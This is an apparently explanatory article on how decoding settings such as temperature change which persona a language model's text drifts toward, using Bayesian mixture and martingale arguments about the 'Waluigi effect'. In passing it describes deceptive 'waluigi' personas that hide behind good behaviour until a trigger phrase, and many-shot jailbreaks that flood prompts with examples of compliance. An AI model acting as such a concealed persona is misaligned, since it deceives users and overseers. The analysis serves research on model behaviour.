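# How decoding settings change which persona a language model's text drifts toward

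## How a language model's predictions become text, and how it infers a persona

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A second component, the decoder, produces the text by picking one piece according to some rule, adding it to the text so far and passing the result back to the network for the next prediction. The simplest rule picks each piece with the probability the model assigned it. Deployed systems often use other rules, which give likely pieces extra weight or discourage repetition.

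The choice of decoding rule can affect who seems to be writing as well as the style. Language models learn from text by many kinds of author, and to predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the words so far which kind is writing. These possible authors are usually called personas, a term that covers both individual characters and broad types of writer. Each new word is further evidence about the persona. If the decoder favors some words beyond their predicted probabilities, it biases that evidence, and over a long text the model's implicit estimate of the persona may shift steadily in one direction.

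### From scores to tokens

Language models handle text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given a text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. These probabilities form the predictive distribution, written *p*, which shows how likely each token is to come next.

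Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-support program has the text "refund order please" and four tokens to choose from: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). The exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. To draw from this distribution, a decoder can lay the four probabilities end to end along a line of length 1 and generate a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.70 falls in the second segment, which starts at 0.637, so the program escalates the case. The network's calculation is deterministic under fixed conditions, so the only randomness in this step comes from the decoder.

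The decoder then appends the chosen token, and the network scores the whole vocabulary again. Chat systems insert markers that show whose turn it is, but nothing in the text records which rule chose a token or how improbable the token was, so the network treats it like any other text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the network's job as predicting which tokens are likely to come next, assuming that the text so far comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. But as generation continues, a growing share of the text so far comes from the decoder.

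Exact sampling means drawing every token from *p* itself. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains what is exact about it. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens, so a decoder that draws one token at a time from *p* produces whole texts with exactly the frequencies that the model assigns to them. Other decoders draw from an altered distribution, written *q*, and five kinds of alteration matter here:

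- Temperature sharpens or flattens the whole distribution: a setting below 1 favours tokens that were already likely, and a setting above 1 favours unlikely ones.
- Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, so the size of the group varies from step to step.
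- Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared.
- Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps those with the highest probability as a whole.

Developers have a practical reason to depart from *p*. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, even tokens that would be absurd in context. If these implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes for illustration, a 500-token text would contain about 15 of them on average and almost certainly at least one. The network conditions everything after it on that token, which Aboulalaâ says is enough to derail the rest of the text. The real percentage will vary with the model and the text.

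### A mixture of possible authors

A base model has had one kind of training only, predicting text from a large corpus. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, treat such a model as a mixture of authors. Whoever wrote a given passage had emotions, beliefs and goals that the corpus does not record. The best prediction of the next utterance is therefore an average over all the states the author could have been in, with more weight on the states that fit the text so far. For a finite list of personas and a single token, the average is

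*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is a possible next token, *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that persona *i* would write it after the text so far, and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that persona. The weights add up to 1. Each weight is a persona belief, in a thin sense of the word: it measures how much a persona contributes to the prediction and implies nothing about conviction or awareness.

Reading a token changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The probability that persona *i* is writing and also writes *x* is *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*). Dividing by the total probability of *x*, from whichever persona, gives the new weight:

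new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

A persona's weight rises when the token was more probable under that persona than under the mixture, and falls when it was less probable.

Suppose a travel diary reads "We put the suitcases in the", and its author is either British or American. Given the text so far, the probability that the author is British is 40%. For simplicity, only three words can follow.

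| Next word | British author | American author | Predictive distribution *p* | Belief in the British author afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boot | 50% | 5% | 23% | 87% |
| trunk | 10% | 55% | 37% | 11% |
| car | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The 23% probability of "boot" is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.05. The British author accounts for 0.20 of that 0.23, so seeing "boot" raises the probability that the author is British from 0.4 to 0.20 / 0.23, or about 0.87. Seeing "car" doesn't change the probability, because both authors are equally likely to use the word.

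The new belief then affects later predictions. Suppose the diary describes a stop at a filling station, where the British author would write "petrol" nine times in ten and the American author one time in ten. With a 40% belief that the author is British, the model would give "petrol" a probability of 42%. After "boot" raises that belief, the model gives it about 80%. The decoder's choice of one word from three has made the rest of the diary likely to be in British English.

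Small clues also add up quickly. Each token multiplies the odds between two personas by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Five tokens that are each twice as likely from the British author therefore multiply the odds by 32, which would raise the belief in that author from 40% to about 96%.

Kang and colleagues derive a base model's resemblance to such a mixture for an ideal limit, in which the corpus is representative and training has fully converged. How closely a real base model resembles one is partly an empirical question. They also compared open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Human dialogue was about as predictable to the base models as their own output, but much less predictable to the tuned models than their own output, which they predicted very well. This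 fits the claim that base models have learned roughly how people write. It is weaker evidence that they are mixtures of this kind, since a model could match human text overall without dividing neatly into recognisable authors.

### Where the persona view comes from

The pseudonymous writer Janus popularized this view in 2022 as simulator theory. The theory distinguishes the simulator (the learned rule for continuing any text) from the simulacra (the characters and situations that appear when the rule runs). Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern every object but don't have any object's traits. In 2023, other writers expressed the theory mathematically, representing each simulacrum as a random process with a weight that changes as the text grows. The dispute over "luigis" (well-behaved characters) and "waluigis" (their hidden opposites) grew out of the same discussions.

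Shanahan and colleagues combined these ideas with the older notion of role play. They argue that a dialogue system built on a language model is closer to an improviser than to an actor with a script, who has settled on a character before the play begins. In their account, the system has a distribution of characters that fit the conversation, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on.

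Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks the system to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The system answers without having chosen an object. Each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each rules out some objects. If the person gives up and asks for the object, the system names one that fits. Regenerating that last reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if the choice had been fixed from the start. In terms of the mixture, each object is a hypothesis that gives "yes" a probability of either 0 or 1, so Bayes' rule simply eliminates the objects that don't fit the answers. The system could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden note, as they acknowledge, but the network would then condition on that note as it does on the rest of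 the text.

They define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling procedure, so changing the decoder produces a different simulator even though the network stays the same.

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published their own version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the basic idea to Janus, Shanahan and others. Their main addition concerns post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further, by examples or rewards, to answer as an assistant. In their formal statement, the first stage of training teaches the model a distribution over personas, and post-training updates that distribution as if each training example were evidence about what the assistant is like. Because the result is still a distribution, context and chance at run time still affect which version of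 the assistant appears. The same account covers many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. The examples act as overwhelming evidence for an assistant that agrees to everything.

Marks and colleagues support the view partly with training experiments. In one that they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds afterwards answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It stated, for instance, that the United States had 38 states, although nobody had trained it on the number of states. The answer makes sense if the model inferred an old-fashioned author from the old-fashioned vocabulary, and it is hard to see what else would explain it. Even so, Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Kang and colleagues think that instruction-tuned models can no longer be described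 simply as mixtures of human authors.

### More than one way to divide the authors

The division into personas is not unique. In the travel diary, *p* gives 23% to "boot", 37% to "trunk" and 40% to "car". An even mixture of two different authors yields the same numbers if one writes the three words with probabilities of 46%, 14% and 40%, and the other with probabilities of 0%, 60% and 40%. Longer texts do not remove the ambiguity. The model can always be treated as a single persona with a weight of 1, or as a mixture with a separate persona for every complete text, each of which writes only that text. A critic can fairly ask what it means to say that the model has an 87% belief in a British author, when other sets of authors would account for its predictions equally well.

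This does not undermine an argument about decoders, which needs only some split whose weights update by Bayes' rule. Such splits are easy to construct. For example, one can sort all possible continuations of a fixed length into two piles by a yes-or-no property, such as whether British spellings outnumber American ones. Each pile defines a persona, which is the model's distribution restricted to that pile. The belief in the first persona is the probability, under the model's predictions, that the finished text will land in the first pile. Both formulas hold exactly for this split because they are ordinary rules of probability applied to a single distribution. A researcher could estimate the belief by drawing many continuations with exact sampling and counting how many land in each pile.

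This reply is limited because a result that holds for every split also holds for pointless ones, so it cannot show that any particular persona is worth tracking. Anyone who claims, for example, that a decoder pushes text towards a more formal author still has to specify how to recognise that author.

The weights can be defined from the predictions alone, so the arithmetic of the update holds whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to them. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether anything does. Marks and colleagues go further, citing research on model internals which finds that a network represents the assistant with the same features it uses for other characters.

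A language model treats every token as evidence about the author, however the token was chosen. For example, a game of 20 questions might have eight equally likely objects left, three of them animals, when the player asks "Is it an animal?" Sampling exactly from the model's predicted distribution, *p*, gives "yes" in three games out of eight on average, while a decoder that always takes the most probable token gives "no" in every game. The model then conditions on that "no" just as it would on an answer drawn from *p*, which rules out the animals. Personas usually differ by degrees, so a single token seldom eliminates one, but a long text gives the decoder thousands of choices, and their effects can add up.

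## Why exact sampling keeps the expected belief constant, and what any other decoder changes

In 2023 a dispute began over whether chatbots turn bad in the long run even with ordinary decoding. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that they must. On this view, a chatbot instructed to behave well is a mixture of a well-behaved luigi and a waluigi who is only pretending to be one. Nardo's example is Bob, a chatbot whose prompt has him say that croissants are terrible. Bob may mean it, or he may be a secret croissant lover in a story about a breakfast tyranny. The second reading is plausible because stories that lay down a strict rule often go on to break it.

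In Nardo's argument for collapse, a waluigi will occasionally say something that a luigi never would, such as praising croissants, and one such remark permanently reduces the luigi's weight to zero. No remark can rule out the waluigi, because a waluigi in disguise can say anything that a luigi can. Since each new token carries some chance of a revealing remark, Nardo concluded that "eventually the LLM will have collapsed into a waluigi".

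Nardo also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned rude and never became polite again in a list of bad conversations. This is weak evidence because the list leaves out conversations that went well, and the users' messages may have kept the chatbot rude. One commenter on the post found that ChatGPT went back to behaving well after a single harmful answer, but had not tested this rigorously.

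### The reply with two letters

Commenters on the post objected to the last step of the argument. A small chance of a slip at every token makes an eventual slip certain only if that chance doesn't shrink too fast, and here it shrinks because every token without a slip is evidence for the luigi. In one commenter's example, the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 0.5.

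The model then predicts A with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and B with probability 0.25. If the decoder draws an A, Bayes' rule raises the belief in Luigi to 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3. If it draws a B, the belief drops to 0. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the starting belief.

The same thing happens at each following token. Each A doubles the odds on Luigi, so after *n* A's in a row the belief in him is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1).

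| A's so far | Chance of getting this far without a B | Belief in Luigi | Chance that the next token is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 25% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.667 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.800 | 10% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 0.889 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 51.6% | 0.970 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 50.05% | 0.999 | 0.05% |

The chance of never seeing a B levels off at 50%, so the chance of ever seeing one is also 50%. In every row, the second column multiplied by the third gives 0.5.

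Nardo was right that the belief in Waluigi can jump to certainty in one token, while the belief in Luigi can rise only gradually. But the small rises happen often enough to offset the rare jump. After ten A's, another A raises the belief in Luigi only from 1024/1025 to 2048/2049. A B would reduce it to zero, but has a probability of only 1 in 2,050, so the expected belief after the next token is still exactly 1024/1025.

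In the comments, Nardo accepted that the transitions were not inevitable, and suggested that the waluigis that survive a developer's training would be subtler than the one in the example, writing exactly like a luigi until a particular phrase triggered them. Under exact sampling, the expected belief would still stay constant. Tokens that both characters are equally likely to write don't change the belief, and if the model itself might produce the triggering phrase, its predictions already include that chance. This argument doesn't cover a phrase that the user types, because the decoder didn't sample it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, proposes a different formal mechanism for waluigis, in which constraints on a model during training change its component personas.

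### The general proof

The balance in the example doesn't depend on the numbers. Under exact sampling, token *x* appears with probability *p*(*x*), and Bayes' rule then changes a persona's weight from *w*ᵢ to *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) / *p*(*x*). To find the expected new weight, multiply each possible result by its probability and add them up:

expected new *w*ᵢ = Σₓ *p*(*x*) × *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) / *p*(*x*) = *w*ᵢ Σₓ *p*ᵢ(*x*) = *w*ᵢ

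The two factors of *p*(*x*) cancel, leaving the sum of one persona's probabilities over all tokens, which is 1. In the travel diary, the three possible words contribute 0.20, 0.04 and 0.16 to the expected belief in the British author, and these add up to the original 0.40.

This is conservation of expected belief. A quantity that behaves this way is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The proof applies again after every token, whatever the text so far, so the expected belief after a thousand tokens equals the current belief.

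The cancellation requires the decoder to sample from the same *p* that is the denominator in Bayes' rule, but *p* doesn't have to be accurate. Even if a model badly mispredicts how British people write, sampling from its *p* keeps its expected belief that the author is British constant.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, study a stricter property for data whose order carries no information, such as patients' results in a drug trial. Given the results so far, a model should make the same prediction for the next patient as for one much further down the list. If its prediction changed on average after it generated imaginary patients, it would have created knowledge out of nothing, which they call an introspective hallucination.

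They report that several real models violate the stricter property. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a model can consistently predict that the fiftieth patient will differ from the first, and its beliefs about the finished list will still obey conservation under exact sampling. But a model that violates the stricter property on such data can't be a mixture of fixed personas who each treat every patient alike. Applying the proof to that model requires a more flexible kind of persona, such as those formed by sorting complete texts into piles.

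### Probabilities are conserved, log-odds are not

Researchers often measure evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two personas' weights. This scale is convenient because each token adds a number to the total. But the expected log-odds change under exact sampling even though the expected belief stays constant, so someone who tracks log-odds may mistake that change for a drift toward one persona.

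In the travel diary, the log-odds that the author is British start at ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. "Boot" raises them by 2.30, "trunk" lowers them by 1.70 and "car" leaves them unchanged. These words have probabilities of 23%, 37% and 40%, so the average change is −0.10. The expected log-odds move towards the American author, while the expected probability that the author is British stays at 0.4.

With two personas of weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the expected change in the log-odds of the first is

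*w* × KL(*p*₁‖*p*₂) − (1 − *w*) × KL(*p*₂‖*p*₁)

The KL divergence, KL(*p*₁‖*p*₂), measures how badly *p*₂ predicts text drawn from *p*₁. It is the average of ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) over such text, in units called nats. The divergence generally differs between the two directions. In the diary, it is 0.98 nats from the British author to the American and 0.82 the other way. With these values, the formula again gives −0.10.

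Nardo cited this asymmetry in support of the collapse argument. It is extreme in the two-letter example. Waluigi predicts Luigi's text fairly well, with a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the divergence from Waluigi to Luigi is infinite because Luigi gives B zero probability. The expected log-odds of Luigi therefore fall to minus infinity after a single token. This happens only because a B reduces Luigi's weight to exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The chance that the first token is B is still only 25%.

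### When one persona really is writing

Conservation also holds only on average over the model's whole mixture of personas, and fails if the text comes from one persona in particular. In the two-letter example, if Luigi is writing, the next token is certain to be A, so the belief in him rises to 2/3. If Waluigi is writing, the belief in Luigi goes to 2/3 half the time and to 0 half the time, for an average of 1/3. Only an even mixture of the two cases brings the average back to 0.5.

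Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities: Dominance and Optimism*, compare what two people expect before a signal arrives. Alice, who doesn't know the state of the world, expects the signal to leave her belief in any given state unchanged on average. Carroll knows the true state and expects Alice's belief in it to rise. He also gives a higher probability than she does to that belief ending up above any given level. In their 2022 paper, *Posterior Probabilities: Nonmonotonicity, Asymptotic Rates, Log-Concavity, and Turán's Inequality*, they consider long sequences of observations. If one hypothesis generates all the observations, the expected belief in that hypothesis never falls from one observation to the next.

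Both statements can hold for the same text. Exact sampling from a mixture of personas produces each text as often as if one persona were picked at the start, with probability equal to its weight, and wrote the whole text. Someone who knew which persona was picked would be in Carroll's position, while the model, without that information, is in Alice's.

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) states the general condition, which is that the data must come from the same probabilities that the inference assumes. The paper notes that a single fixed truth breaks this condition for anyone who starts out uncertain. A human user's messages also break it, because the model did not generate them. If a user consistently writes in British English, the belief that the user is British should rise, and conservation of expected belief gives no reason to expect otherwise.

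### Where the belief settles

Because the belief neither rises nor falls on average and must stay between 0 and 1, it cannot wander up and down forever.

Suppose a contract's price always equals the current belief in Luigi. Under exact sampling, the expected profit from trading it is zero. A trader repeatedly buys at 0.4 or less and sells when the price next reaches 0.6 or more. Each completed round earns at least 0.2, and a contract still held at the end loses at most 0.4, since its price can't fall below zero. Because the expected profit is zero, the expected number of completed rounds can't exceed 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The same reasoning works for any two price levels, so the belief can't keep swinging between them, and with probability 1 it approaches some final value. Joseph Doob proved results of this kind in the mid-20th century.

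If the text keeps providing evidence that distinguishes the personas, the belief in a persona will end at 0 or 1. Because its average is still *w*, it must end at 1 with probability *w*. So the mixture in Nardo's post may well collapse, but the probability that it collapses into a given character equals that character's current weight. If two personas become impossible to tell apart, the belief may instead stop somewhere between 0 and 1. One commenter suggested that the belief in a luigi might level off at 0.8 as further proof of sincerity became harder to find.

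*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper, uses Doob's work to show that the belief finds the true hypothesis when that hypothesis is drawn from the starting beliefs and generates the observations. It also shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the belief in the true hypothesis never drops below δ times its starting value. If Waluigi is writing and the belief in him starts at 0.5, there is at most a 10% chance that it ever falls below 0.05. In the two-letter example, the actual chance is about 3%, since the belief falls that low only after five A's in a row.

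Statisticians also use the result in reverse, to recover a current belief from simulated future data. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong and colleagues (2021) draw imaginary observations from a predictive distribution, adding each one to the data before drawing the next. They compute a parameter value from the completed data set and repeat the procedure many times. If the predictions come from ordinary Bayesian inference, the resulting values follow exactly the Bayesian posterior given the real data. Similarly, a researcher could generate many long texts from one prompt by exact sampling and count how many settle on Luigi. That share estimates the model's belief in Luigi at the prompt. With another decoder, the share may differ from that belief.

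### What limited context does

Some commenters thought the original claim could still be defended, because a language model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a text is longer than this window, a system may delete the oldest tokens, along with the evidence they contained.

One commenter changed the two-letter example so that Waluigi writes only B's after his first B. Suppose the window holds ten tokens. It can contain at most ten A's, so the belief in Waluigi never falls below 1/1025, and the chance of a B never falls below half of that, or 1 in 2,050 per token. The chance of producing no B in 10,000 tokens is therefore less than 1%. After the first B, the window always contains a B, so the belief in Luigi stays at zero.

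Nardo's conclusion is correct in this case because deleting a token is not an application of Bayes' rule. With a full memory, the eleventh A would slightly raise the belief in Luigi, offsetting the small risk of a B. But a window of ten drops the first A when the eleventh arrives, so the belief stays at 1024/1025 and nothing offsets the risk.

Nardo took up the point in a follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which treats the running system as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Here the state is the full contents of the context window. In a toy model with friendly and unfriendly tokens, much like the commenter's, the window eventually fills with unfriendly tokens whatever it held at the start. But Nardo acknowledged that there are other traps besides waluigis, and that some are more likely. A model can get stuck repeating "the dog and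 the dog" just as permanently.

How much this matters depends on the length of the window, how subtle the waluigi is, and which tokens the system deletes. In the two-letter example, a window of 20 tokens cuts the chance of a B to about 1 in 2 million per token. A waluigi who slips only once in a thousand tokens is harder to rule out, because each token without a slip is only weak evidence against him. After 2,048 such tokens, the belief in him would still be about 11%, and with a window of that length, a slip would come after roughly 9,000 further tokens on average. If the system always keeps an opening passage that only a luigi could have written, the belief in the luigi stays at 100%.

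None of this applies to a text that fits in the context window, because the model can condition on every earlier token. Any drift in its expected belief must then come from the decoder or from tokens that someone else wrote.

### The drift under any other decoder

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* also warns against confusing the probabilities of what the running system will do with the probabilities the model assigns in predicting the author of the text. Under exact sampling, both give the same chances for the next token. Any other decoder draws tokens from *q*, while the model keeps updating as if they came from *p*.

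The proof of conservation needs only one change to cover this case. The updated weight after token *x* is the same as before, but the token now appears with probability *q*(*x*):

expected new *w*ᵢ = Σₓ *q*(*x*) × *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

The *p*(*x*) no longer cancels. Write *r*(*x*) for the reweighting ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which is above 1 for tokens that the decoder favours and below 1 for tokens that it suppresses. The sum becomes *w*ᵢ Σₓ *p*ᵢ(*x*) *r*(*x*), which is the old weight times the average ratio over the tokens that persona *i* would write. Subtracting the old weight gives the drift:

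driftᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (average of *r* under *p*ᵢ − 1)

A persona's weight rises if the decoder favours that persona's words on average, and falls if the decoder suppresses them. These changes add up to zero across all the personas because the weights always add up to 1.

There is an equivalent formula in terms of covariance, which is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Under *p*, the average of *r* is 1, since the probabilities in *q* add up to 1. The average of the updated belief is *w*ᵢ, by conservation. The average of their product is the expected belief under the decoder. Therefore

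driftᵢ = covariance, under *p*, of *r* with the updated belief in persona *i*

So the decoder pushes the belief upwards if the tokens it favours tend to be the ones that count as evidence for the persona.

Take the two-letter example again, with a decoder that draws A 90% of the time instead of 75%.

| Token | *p* | *q* | *r* | Belief in Luigi afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 2/3 |
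| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |

The expected belief in Luigi is now 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, a rise of 0.1. The first formula gives the same rise. Luigi writes only A's, so his average ratio is 1.2 and his drift is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Waluigi's average ratio is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so belief in him falls by 0.1. The covariance is also 0.1, because the average under *p* of *r* times the updated belief is 0.75 × 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the product of their separate averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

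The formula also covers text written by a single persona *i*, which is the same as text from a decoder with *q* = *p*ᵢ. The reweighting ratio is then *p*ᵢ/*p*, which is the updated belief in persona *i* divided by *w*ᵢ. The covariance of a quantity with a positive multiple of itself can't be negative, so the belief in the true author never falls on average, as Hart and Rinott found.

### When the drift is zero

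Exact sampling makes *r* equal to 1 for every token, so it causes no drift in any persona. But a decoder can also change the text substantially without causing drift. Suppose a decoder raises the probability of "car" in the travel diary from 40% to 70% and reduces "boot" and "trunk" by the same factor. Then *r* is 1.75 for "car" and 0.5 for the other two. Both authors write "car" 40% of the time, so the average *r* for each is 0.4 × 1.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1, and neither gains. The only change is that the informative words, "boot" and "trunk", are rarer, so the belief will tend to move more slowly.

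There is also no drift if the model is already certain of the persona, or if the candidate personas would all give the next token the same probabilities. In both cases the updated belief doesn't depend on which token is chosen, so it can't covary with the decoder's reweighting, even if the decoder favors some tokens over others.

The direction of the change depends on which tokens the decoder favors, not on whether a persona is good or bad. Suppose A is a confident stock phrase and B is an admission of doubt. One possible author is a bluffer who always writes A, and the other is an honest adviser who writes A and B equally often. With the same numbers as before, a decoder that draws A 90% of the time raises the expected belief in the bluffer from 0.5 to 0.6. A decoder that draws A only 60% of the time lowers it to 0.4.

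Nardo expected the bad persona to win whatever the decoder, but the drift formula implies that the same decoder can favour a good persona in one conversation and a bad one in the next, depending on which of them uses the words it boosts. If a waluigi reveals himself only through improbable remarks, a decoder that suppresses improbable tokens would lower the belief in him. It would do so by removing the evidence that he is a waluigi, but the rising belief in the luigi would still make luigi-like text more probable at the next step.

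This is the drift for one token. Over a long text, each new belief changes *p*, which changes the *q* that the decoder makes from it, so the drift has to be recalculated at every step.

### Undoing the drift with weights

A researcher who has text from an altered decoder can still recover the average that exact sampling would have given. The method is to give each sampled token a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the inverse of the reweighting ratio. Tokens that the decoder drew too often then count for less. The weighted average of the updated belief is

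Σₓ *q*(*x*) × (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × updated *w*ᵢ = Σₓ *p*(*x*) × updated *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ

In the example, each A gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.9, or 0.83, and each B gets a weight of 2.5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.83 × 2/3 = 0.5 for Luigi and also 0.5 for Waluigi. The weight of a text with many tokens is the product of its tokens' weights.

The weights correct an average over many texts, but each text still contains the tokens the decoder chose, and the model's later predictions still depend on them.

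The correction fails if the decoder gives no probability to a token that the model considers possible. A decoder that always takes the most probable token would write A every time, with a weight of 0.75 / 1 = 0.75. The weighted average for Luigi is 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, which is correct because a B would have contributed nothing to it. For Waluigi it is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, half of what it should be. The other half would come from texts that begin with B, but the sample has none to reweight. In general, the weighted average for a persona is *w*ᵢ times the share of that persona's probability that lies on the tokens the decoder kept. Dividing by the total weight makes the two figures add up to 1 again, but it also returns them to the uncorrected beliefs, 2/3 and 1/3.

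Even when the decoder keeps every token, the correction becomes unreliable for long texts, because a few texts get enormous weights and dominate the average. With *p* and *q* fixed at the example's values, the average squared weight is 0.75²/0.9 + 0.25²/0.1 = 1.25 for one token, and 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion, for a hundred. By a common rule of thumb, matching the precision of a single exact sample would take about that many weighted texts. In a real mixture the probabilities change as the belief does, so the average squared weight may grow more slowly or faster. Even so, anyone who can run the model would usually do better to draw new texts by exact sampling.

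## Temperature applied token by token

In the two-letter example, drawing A 90% of the time instead of 75% raised the expected belief in Luigi from 0.5 to 0.6. An ordinary decoder does exactly this at a temperature of 0.5. Whether a lower temperature helps the well-behaved character in general depends on how each persona distributes probability over the next tokens.

### The formula

A decoder at temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

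*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)^(1/*T*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of *p*(*y*)^(1/*T*) over every token *y* in the vocabulary. Most software divides the logits by *T* before applying the softmax. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same distribution.

If one token is three times as probable as another under *p*, it is nine times as probable at *T* = 0.5 and about 1.7 times as probable at *T* = 2. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. The ranking of the tokens is the same at every temperature.

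As *T* falls towards 0, the ratios grow without limit and the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, so the limit is greedy choice. The formula would divide by zero at *T* = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the top token. As *T* grows, the ratios approach 1 and *q* approaches a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, including tokens that make no sense in context.

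Dividing *q* by *p* gives the reweighting ratio:

*r*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)^(1/*T* − 1) / *Z*

The exponent is positive at temperatures below 1, so *r* is higher for more probable tokens, and negative at temperatures above 1, so *r* is higher for less probable ones. At *T* = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so *r*(*x*) is *p*(*x*)/*Z*, and *Z* is the sum of the squared probabilities. With 75% for A and 25% for B, *Z* is 0.625, which gives the earlier ratios of 1.2 and 0.4.

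The *p* in this ratio is the whole mixture's prediction, so the drift formula implies that a persona gains at a low temperature if the tokens it would write are probable under the mixture. Their probability under the persona itself matters only through the persona's share of the mixture.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln *p*(*x*) over tokens drawn from *p*, in nats, and it is 0 when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show that temperature sampling maximises the expected logit plus *T* times the entropy. At *T* = 0 the entropy term vanishes and the top token gets all the probability. Mattei and Loureiro describe the same tempered distribution as the closest to *p*, as measured by KL(*q*‖*p*), among all distributions *q* with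 a given entropy.

In one sense, temperature makes a prediction sharper or flatter while changing *p* as little as possible. The persona beliefs can still drift, because neither description contains a term for them.

### The two-letter example at different temperatures

The model's odds for A start at 3 to 1. At *T* = 2, the decoder takes the square root of these odds, giving √3 to 1, or a 63% probability of A. The belief in Luigi still goes to 2/3 after A and to 0 after B, so the expected belief is two thirds of the probability of A.

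| Temperature | Chance that the first letter is A | Expected belief in Luigi after it | Chance that B never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.60 | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.42 | 15% |
| Uniform limit | 50% | 0.33 | 0% |

The last column requires a product, because each A changes the next prediction. As long as no B has appeared, the model's odds of A to B are 3 to 1 at the first letter, then 5 to 1, 9 to 1, 17 to 1 and so on. Each temperature turns these odds into a different sequence of probabilities for A:

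- At *T* = 1, the product is 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 × …, which approaches 0.5.
- At *T* = 0.5, the decoder squares the odds, and 9/10 × 25/26 × 81/82 × 289/290 × … approaches about 0.85.
- At *T* = 2, the decoder takes the square root of the odds, and 0.634 × 0.691 × 0.750 × 0.805 × … approaches about 0.15.

At *T* = 0.5, the text settles on Luigi 85% of the time, although the model initially assigned him a probability of 50%. Almost all of the other 15% comes from the first two letters, which have an 87% chance of both being A's. At *T* = 2, the chance of a B falls much more slowly. After nine A's in a row, the chance that the tenth letter is a B is still 3%, compared with 0.1% at *T* = 1.

 

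Nardo's argument for collapse requires that a B be certain to appear eventually. This is true only in the uniform limit, where the decoder ignores the model's predictions.

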